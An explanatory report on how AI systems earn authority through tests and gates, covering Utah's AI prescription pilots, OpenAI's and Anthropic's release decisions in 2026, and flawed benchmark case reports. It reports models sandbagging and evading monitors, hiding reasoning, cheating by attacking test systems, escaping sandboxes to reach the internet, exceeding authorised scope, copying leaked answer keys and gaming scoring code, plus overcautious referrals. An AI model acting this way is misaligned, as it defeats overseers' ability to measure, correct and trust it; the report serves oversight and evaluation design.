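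Software set to a very cautious threshold can also take easy cases out of a radiologist's queue. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested a commercial program on X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. The program correctly identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays. At that setting, it could report only 28% of the normal ones by itself, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. A claims agent tuned to the same standard might save handlers much less work than its builders expect.

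### Changing a cleared device within fixed limits

If every update to a medical device needed a new application, manufacturers would have a reason to leave known faults alone. A US law of 2022 therefore lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner;
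2. a protocol for making and testing each change, including the data, the acceptance criteria and the way users will learn of the update;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Under the plan, a manufacturer can release an update without another application, but only if the update meets its acceptance criteria and keeps the device within its intended use. A change outside the plan may need a new application. A triage program could therefore become better at finding haemorrhages under the plan, but it could not gain permission to clear scans.

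For the insurer, the equivalent would be a written list of updates that the claims agent may receive after promotion, such as new invoice templates, with a test for each update. The list would exclude raising the payment limit. A manufacturer's protocol should also guard against adaptive reuse, for example by supplying fresh images for each update.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah lets software act as a prescriber. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of certain state rules for a company that agrees to a supervised trial. Under one such agreement, the telehealth company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must refer cases that are complex or contain conflicting information, and patients and pharmacists can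 ask for a doctor at any time.

The stages appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft":

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every decision before the renewal reaches a pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself and doctors review every decision afterwards.
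3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Some press accounts give figures that differ from those in the agreement, which is the better authority. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the figure as 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample.

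The first stage is approval mode, and the other two are bounded autonomous operation with different amounts of auditing. The system therefore gains most of its new authority in one step, after 250 patients. By the third stage, audits would find rare errors slowly. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were harmful, there would be ten harmful renewals a month, and a 5% sample would include one every two months on average.

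The agreement's gates are loose. It names the measures for each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks. The office's director can amend the protocol in writing during the trial. The agreement also provides for regular updates to the system, so the count of 250 patients can span several versions. Either side can end the trial at any time, which gives the state strong power to withdraw the system's authority, though the rule for expanding that authority is vague.

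#### The first results

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information first for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Overall, doctors agreed with the system on about 85% of requests.

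Fierce Healthcare also gives a figure of 97%, which counts every renewal that either of two doctors accepted. The second doctor reviewed cases in which the first wanted more information. No second review is reported for renewals the first doctor accepted, so the extra opinion could only raise the figure. The sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic. They also judged each case from the information the system had collected, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor and the system could agree and both be wrong.

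According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is a useful standard because no system can match every doctor when doctors differ. The slides also record that the state had begun an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first stage, in which a doctor checks the system first, so the results and the absence of serious incidents don't show how it performs without that check.

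Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could respond to the overcautious referrals by tuning the system to approve more requests. The tuned system would be a different candidate, so the 91% would not automatically apply to it.

#### Objections from doctors

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the worry about immediate harm, but the board's main objection was to the later stages, in which the system would act first.

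The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone cannot show that the system is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Agreement rates are not enough because a doctor can stop a bad renewal in the first stage, so the trial does not measure what happens to patients when nobody intervenes. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in TechTarget, warned that a company may change its tool considerably after acceptance without facing the same scrutiny again.

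#### Stricter gates in the later pilots

Utah's later agreements include pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a pilot with Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. A third company, Nolla Health, may issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives Nolla's criteria, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives its case counts.

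| Pilot | Doctors review before issue | Doctors review all cases afterwards | Later checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | None stated |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stop |

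A hard stop is a reason to refer the patient at once, such as a condition that rules out the drug. Nolla must therefore pass a hard gate on these cases as well as meet a required average. The gate is a stronger test when more patients have a hard stop, and there may be only a handful among the first 100 acne patients.

If the companies measure agreement in the same way, Doctronic's 91% would fail both other pilots' standards, and its 97% would still fail Legion's. This shows how much the first agreement left unspecified, but it doesn't prove that Doctronic's system is worse, because the drugs differ.

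The state may also be changing its view of what counts as supervision. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a November 2026 draft law under which a review is meaningful only if it happens before an output reaches the patient. Checking only a sample would not qualify, nor would review by a doctor with too many cases to judge each one. By that definition, the second and third stages of all three pilots involve no meaningful review. The draft would allow such systems only in supervised trials like Utah's, and would bar the trial agreements from waiving malpractice liability.

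### Why good records do not prove that gates work

If Utah's pilots end after a year without a serious injury, the gates might explain the result, but so might the choice of low-risk drugs, the pharmacists or the companies' own caution. A company that volunteers for a public trial has strong reasons to be careful while the state is watching. Nobody can tell how much the stages improved safety without comparing these companies with similar ones that received the same authority all at once.

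Some of a gate's mistakes also go undetected. If California refuses a company a driverless permit, the company's cars never drive without a safety driver, so nobody learns whether the refusal prevented crashes or delayed a safe service. The records contain only companies that passed, including a few, such as Cruise, that later failed.

The Houston stroke trial suggests a practical way to do better. If ten types of claim have passed the insurer's gates, the insurer could promote the agent for one randomly chosen type each month instead of all ten at once. Meanwhile, it could count the wrong payments handlers make on the remaining types under the same weather, prices and frauds. This comparison would measure the effect of giving the agent authority after a pass.

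To test the gates, the insurer would also have to follow the candidates that fail. It could run them in shadow mode for another three months and count the claims they would have paid wrongly. If they did as well as the candidates that passed, the gates would cost the insurer money without making its payments safer.

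## Release decisions at frontier AI companies

State agencies and the FDA set the conditions for driverless cars and medical software. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly write their own conditions, run their own tests and decide whether a model has passed. Several publish the rules they follow, and in 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, delayed models or training runs on safety grounds.

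### How a test result becomes a permission

The claims agent earns authority by scoring well. In the best-known tests at frontier companies, a high score can lead to restrictions instead, because these tests measure dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software or helping to make a biological weapon. Each company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could do serious harm. A model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards before the company may release it or, in some cases, continue developing it.

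When a high score counts against release, some testing errors have the opposite of their usual effect. If a test's answers have leaked into the training data, the model looks more dangerous than it is, and the likely mistake is a false stop. A false pass happens when the test makes the model look weaker than it is, for example because the testers gave it poor tools. Company policies therefore call for tests that draw out a model's full abilities, usually before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

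A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected in tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. Undetected sandbagging weakens any finding that a model is below a threshold, though it hardly matters for a model already rated at the highest level of danger.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The leaders who make the final decision therefore also manage the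 people who build the models. The insurer avoided this arrangement by putting its head of claims in charge of the release gate.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats. The first is that the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI fixed this wording before it tested Astra, but the wording doesn't specify a number of systems or a success rate, so experts have to judge whether a model meets the threshold.

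### Three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind's framework uses alert thresholds, which should trigger before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The table describes that framework as of 2025 and the other two companies' practice in 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
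|---|---|---|---|
| Are the criteria fixed beforehand? | Yes, in words; leadership judges whether safeguards are sufficient | Yes, but the company had updated two thresholds by August 2026 | Yes, with alert thresholds below the dangerous level |
| Do outsiders test? | Yes, as a supplement to OpenAI's own tests | Yes, including METR | The policy expresses an intention to explore outside oversight |
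| Is internal use gated? | Yes, by an alignment evaluation introduced for Astra | Yes, by a review before internal deployment | For some large internal deployments |
| What does failure trigger? | No release; at the Critical level, limits on development too | A delay, if Anthropic is ahead of its competitors | A response plan that internal councils must approve |

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by staying within the limits of its task. No outsider in the table can block a model's release. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that most testing also remains inside the companies.

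The gates on internal use depend largely on voluntary rules. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law, and it covers the company's externally deployed models but only some internal uses. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that the document contains no binding rules on internal deployment.

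### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. OpenAI treated an unanswered question as a reason to stop, which is the cautious rule that Srivastava proposed for unresolved assertions.

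OpenAI was already slowing model development because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for deployment. This form of training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

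The same document describes a gate that operates during training. Software monitors what a model does and, where possible, how it reasons. If it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if it never leads to a pause, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers.

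According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it formally rated Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

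OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. By then the main question was whether the safeguards worked, and on those tests a high score is good. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in 12 still got past the model's refusals, so OpenAI depends on other layers, such as classifiers that look for misuse, to catch the rest.

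OpenAI also gave both models very hard security tasks and planted opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but the announcement does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit for Astra's true rate.

Monitoring is meant to catch what the other safeguards miss, and Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over the reasoning it writes out and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors. OpenAI released it partly because it had been less likely to break safety rules in other tests. That may have been a reasonable judgement, but OpenAI let an improvement in one safeguard make up for a decline in another. A hard gate requiring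 each new model to be at least as easy to monitor as the last would have blocked Astra.

Astra's permission was also limited by function and customer. OpenAI initially reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI plans to extend access to all customers approved for its most advanced security tier. It reports that its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Withholding such a model from defenders would also do harm, because attackers can still exploit flaws that nobody reports.

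Anyone who builds on Astra has to plan for the monitoring, which OpenAI warns may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface will stop. If the insurer's agent used that interface, its software would need to return any interrupted claim to a handler and check whether a payment had already gone out.

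OpenAI continued to change the tests after it released Astra. On 22 September it recorded in Astra's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix (OpenAI, 2026). This makes later models easier to compare with Astra, provided that readers can still tell which results OpenAI had when it decided to release Astra.

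### The model that OpenAI held back

On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a policy document OpenAI published in November. The company has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

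The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's November policy document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also describes the decision and requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage.

GPT-6.1 is the clearest example of a frontier company blocking a public release because a model failed an alignment test. OpenAI had much to lose by stopping the release, so the release gate was unlikely to be only for show. But the public cannot tell whether the decision was correct, as with a refused permit for driverless cars.

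### Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Its system card reports that the model reached one weapons-related threshold but not the next. The second finding matters more for the release because it meant that the stricter safeguards attached to the higher threshold were not required. A weak test could produce that finding by mistake. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an assessment of Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic and dated the day of the release. METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies give it access to their models.

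Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists recently updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. An updated threshold may be stricter, looser or just clearer. In each case, a model that falls below it has passed a different exam from the one its predecessor took, so readers need both the old and new wording to compare the two models.

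The more important change had come in February, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. In the earlier policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, a delay depends partly on whether the company leads its competitors. While it does, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or has used up its lead. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* quotes that clause in a hypothetical account of how such a delay would work.

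#### The argument for the change

Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others continued without strong safeguards. In that case, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Responsible developers would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

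The argument assumes that the competitors would not also slow down, and that Anthropic's model would be less dangerous than theirs even without adequate safeguards. The first assumption is plausible in a close race. The second is harder to defend, because the pledge applied only when Anthropic had failed to make its own model safe enough.

TheZvi reports Calvin's criticism that the new policy abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had cost it money, including strict filtering of biological information and a delay to its Mythos model. TheZvi accepts that the costs were substantial. But a record of costly choices, unlike a gate, does not let outsiders know in advance what the company will do when the next choice costs more.

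The new rule also protects least when competition is closest, because a company with no lead has no obligation to delay under that clause, however dangerous its model is. If every company adopted it, two equally advanced companies could each use the other as a reason to continue. The insurer would have a similar rule if it let an agent that had failed its exam pay claims whenever a rival's agent was already doing so.

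#### When thresholds should change

Companies still have good reason to revise thresholds. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before any model approached the abilities it described. Some early thresholds were bound to be vague or to measure the wrong thing, and keeping a bad one would cause both false stops and false passes. METR notes that the companies expect to change their policies as they learn more about the risks.

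This case is strongest for changes to the measurement. A company may discover that a biology test is too easy, or that it ignores the laboratory skills an attacker would need. It could announce a better test before evaluating the next model, and report the current model's result under both versions. Anthropic's February change instead altered what the company would do after a model failed. Better knowledge of biology or cybersecurity could not justify that change, so the justification had to come from competitors' behaviour.

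Anthropic has partly replaced fixed commitments with public goals that have target dates. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It reached the goal on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Goals like this let outsiders follow the company's progress, but missing one would not by itself stop a release.

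In November, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from that month to January, even though its policy had become less strict. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company raised the safety and security standards it must meet before pre-training begins and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He also said that no incident had prompted it.

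The delay is evidence that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost without a binding pledge. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do if it were behind, or if making a model safe took a year instead of six weeks. TheZvi raises a more basic objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Amodei has to assume careful operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If that assumption is wrong, a developer could pass well-run gates and still build something too dangerous.

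### Gates before training and internal use

The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation and the September incident during training, so a gate just before public release would have come too late for both. OpenAI therefore ran its alignment evaluation for Astra, which it describes as mandatory, before broader internal use.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes an even earlier gate. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, like the one California requires from makers of driverless cars.

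OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents where a model behaved in unintended ways. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of ability. A safety case for training is also harder to write than one for release, because the model that needs testing does not exist yet. Developers have to argue from earlier versions and from the strength of the barriers around the training run. If they rely on the barriers, they need to test the barriers against a model as capable as the one they expect to produce.

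Anthropic's August *Risk Report* is an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as a sudden change in abilities as models grow. An outside reviewer can dispute a particular claim instead of accepting or rejecting an overall assurance. According to TheZvi, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

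Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legally requiring early gates. As Mathur describes the plan, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they considered the risk unacceptable. This would fill the largest gap in the current frameworks, which leave these decisions to the company that wants to proceed.

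### Bringing outsiders into the decision

Companies have used outside testers for years, but on terms that limited what the public learned. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), then approved which non-public information it could disclose. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, in a later pilot, outside reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system and had not verified the company's repairs when they published their summary.

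In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team such access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

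OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives their main tasks and limits, as described in TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
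| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a wider study of monitoring still needs an agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms give it some independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

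Critics argue that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. It expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Companies also fear that evaluators could take secrets to competitors.

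An outsider who can examine only what the company selects may never hear about failures its staff discuss among themselves. Still, an assessor who can test unreleased models and training data is in a much better position than one who reads only a system card.

#### Voluntary promises and laws

In September, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of meeting that pledge. The accord therefore seems to have had some influence, though Altman had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing.

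Binding requirements are weaker than companies' promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it does not require an audit. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI urged Congress to adopt national testing standards and independent assessments for the most advanced systems, and promised to support state legislation in the meantime.

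A national law could also remove some protections. Calvin objects that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. Amodei's November essay opposes broad limits on state law, according to TheZvi.

States can also act after a failure. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can make careless gating expensive, but only after something has gone wrong.

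### Judging a company's gates from outside

The record from August to November contains fewer than a dozen major decisions at two companies, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The motives behind the decisions are hard to separate. OpenAI's August delays followed both the Hugging Face break-in and the warning about Astra, so nobody can tell whether its framework would have caused the same delays without the break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to appear careful and to release products quickly.

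Outsiders also hear more about the gates that stop a model than about those it passes. If staff waived a test or chose an easier one, the company might have nothing to announce. As with the driverless permits, no one can know what would have happened without the gates.

Companies have good reasons to keep tests about weapons and cyberattacks secret, but they could still let outsiders check that the criteria had not changed. Before testing a model, a company could publish a fingerprint of a file containing its tests, its thresholds and its planned response to each result, as the insurer does with its exam. After the release decision, an embedded evaluator could check the file against the fingerprint and report whether the company had followed its plan. TheZvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors has the job of checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

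## Case reports of exams that gave the wrong answer

An exam can give the wrong answer even if nobody has altered it. Several operators have published accounts of exams that passed a bad system, failed a good one or produced a score that nobody could interpret. The causes included leaked answers, errors in the answer key and scoring code that rewarded the wrong thing. A system may also recognise an exam and behave better than it would in live work. These accounts help explain how exams fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because operators choose which failures to publish.

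### Leaked answers

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures in PROCTOR, a system Wahi built to improve AI agents automatically. In each round, a language model proposes a change to an agent's prompt. Software runs the agent on a set of cases and keeps the change unless the score falls. Another language model, the judge, marks many of the answers. Wahi ran the system and its prototypes for several months on ten sets of cases, nine from contract and compliance review and one from rating software quality.

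In early tests on 47 contract cases, the agent scored 100% by copying the expected answers from earlier test results saved in its workspace. After Wahi removed the file tools and the saved results, the score fell to 68.1% (32 of 47). Agents also scored 100% on five other sets when they had access to the saved answers. Without that access, scores on the six sets ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

The clean scores are uncertain too. A result of 32 out of 47 is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 80%. In one clean test, four cases timed out because the prompt still told the agent to open a file it could no longer reach, so removing the tools probably lowered some scores. But neither problem could explain six perfect results.

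Wahi discovered the leak by accident, because one of the 47 cases had a faulty answer key. The key required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening passage as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, so an agent that gave it had almost certainly seen the key. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and calls them canary cases, after the fake credentials that security staff use to detect intruders. If an agent scores 100% on a set containing one, he looks for a leak before trusting the result.

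The insurer could include a claim with a clear invoice for 300 euros and put 417.36 euros in the key. An odd sum works better than a wrong "approve" or "refuse", which an agent could match by mistake. The insurer should check for that sum directly instead of waiting for a perfect score, because an agent that copied most of the answers might still get another case wrong. Wahi acknowledges that a system that copied selectively could avoid detection by deliberately failing the canary, but he has not seen this happen.

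The exam should have been inaccessible to the agent as well as to its builders. Fixing the cases in advance would not have prevented the leak.

Public exams can also leak through training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from the histories of open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or of the original fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

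OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the project had added such a setting at about that time. These tasks worked as accidental canaries, though weaker ones than Wahi's, because a good programmer can sometimes guess the name a project would choose.

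Sealing the exam in 2024 would have helped only a little, because the projects had already published the fixes. OpenAI now recommends tasks that experts write privately.

### Wrong answer keys

In a programming exam, the hidden tests do the work of an answer key. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

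- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description did not mention, such as a function with a particular name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One project had repaired three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 bad tasks are still 16% of the 500. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, a higher score may show only that a model is better at guessing or remembering what the tests require.

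Three experts reviewed every task before OpenAI froze the set, but they missed some errors, which then stayed in it. Reviewers can't easily tell from reading a test that it will reject a good solution nobody has written yet. The insurer could find such errors by having several experienced handlers and an older agent take the exam before sealing it, then reviewing every case where a strong answer differs from the key.

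OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 (27.4%) to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found that between 15% and 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher partly because it includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes.

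The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks, but the agents' review left only 531 tasks that were not broken, and the engineers' review left 482. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these passes could be due to lenient tests, and others to leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

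An operator can also bias the score when correcting the answer key. Suppose the insurer's agent scores 95.5% on a 1,000-case exam and the builders dispute 20 of its 45 errors. If the handlers decide the key was wrong in 12 of those cases, the score rises to 96.7%, just above the pass mark. Nobody has looked for cases where the key wrongly accepted the agent's answer, so the corrections could only raise the score. The insurer should also review a random sample of passes.

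Wahi's report describes how tuning an agent to a wrong answer key made it worse at its job. Human reviewers had judged contract clauses, and a program converted their decisions into labels. When the program did not find a particular piece of text in a record, it labelled the clause acceptable, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One contract with this label lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the scoring system counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser, the model that proposes changes to the agent's prompt, then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the agent's score.

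Comparing a sample of labels with the reviewers' comments would probably have exposed the fault. Freezing the exam would have preserved it, and a second exam would have had the same fault if the same program had produced its labels.

### Scoring code that rewards the wrong thing

In an early prototype, Wahi used a similar loop to bring the judge's 1-to-5 ratings of software closer to a set of reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the judge's whole marking guide with a placeholder. Without a guide, the judge produced text that the scoring code could not read, and the code recorded every rating as a 3. The original judge had tended to give 4s and 5s, which were further from the reference ratings on average than a constant 3. The mean error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the placeholder as the best version of the guide.

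Freezing the scoring code would only have made this mistake repeatable. An unreadable answer should have counted as a failure, just like a gate check that does not run. The insurer could also test the exam before sealing it by running deliberately useless agents through it, including one that returns nothing and one that gives every claim the same answer. If either scores well, the scoring code is not ready.

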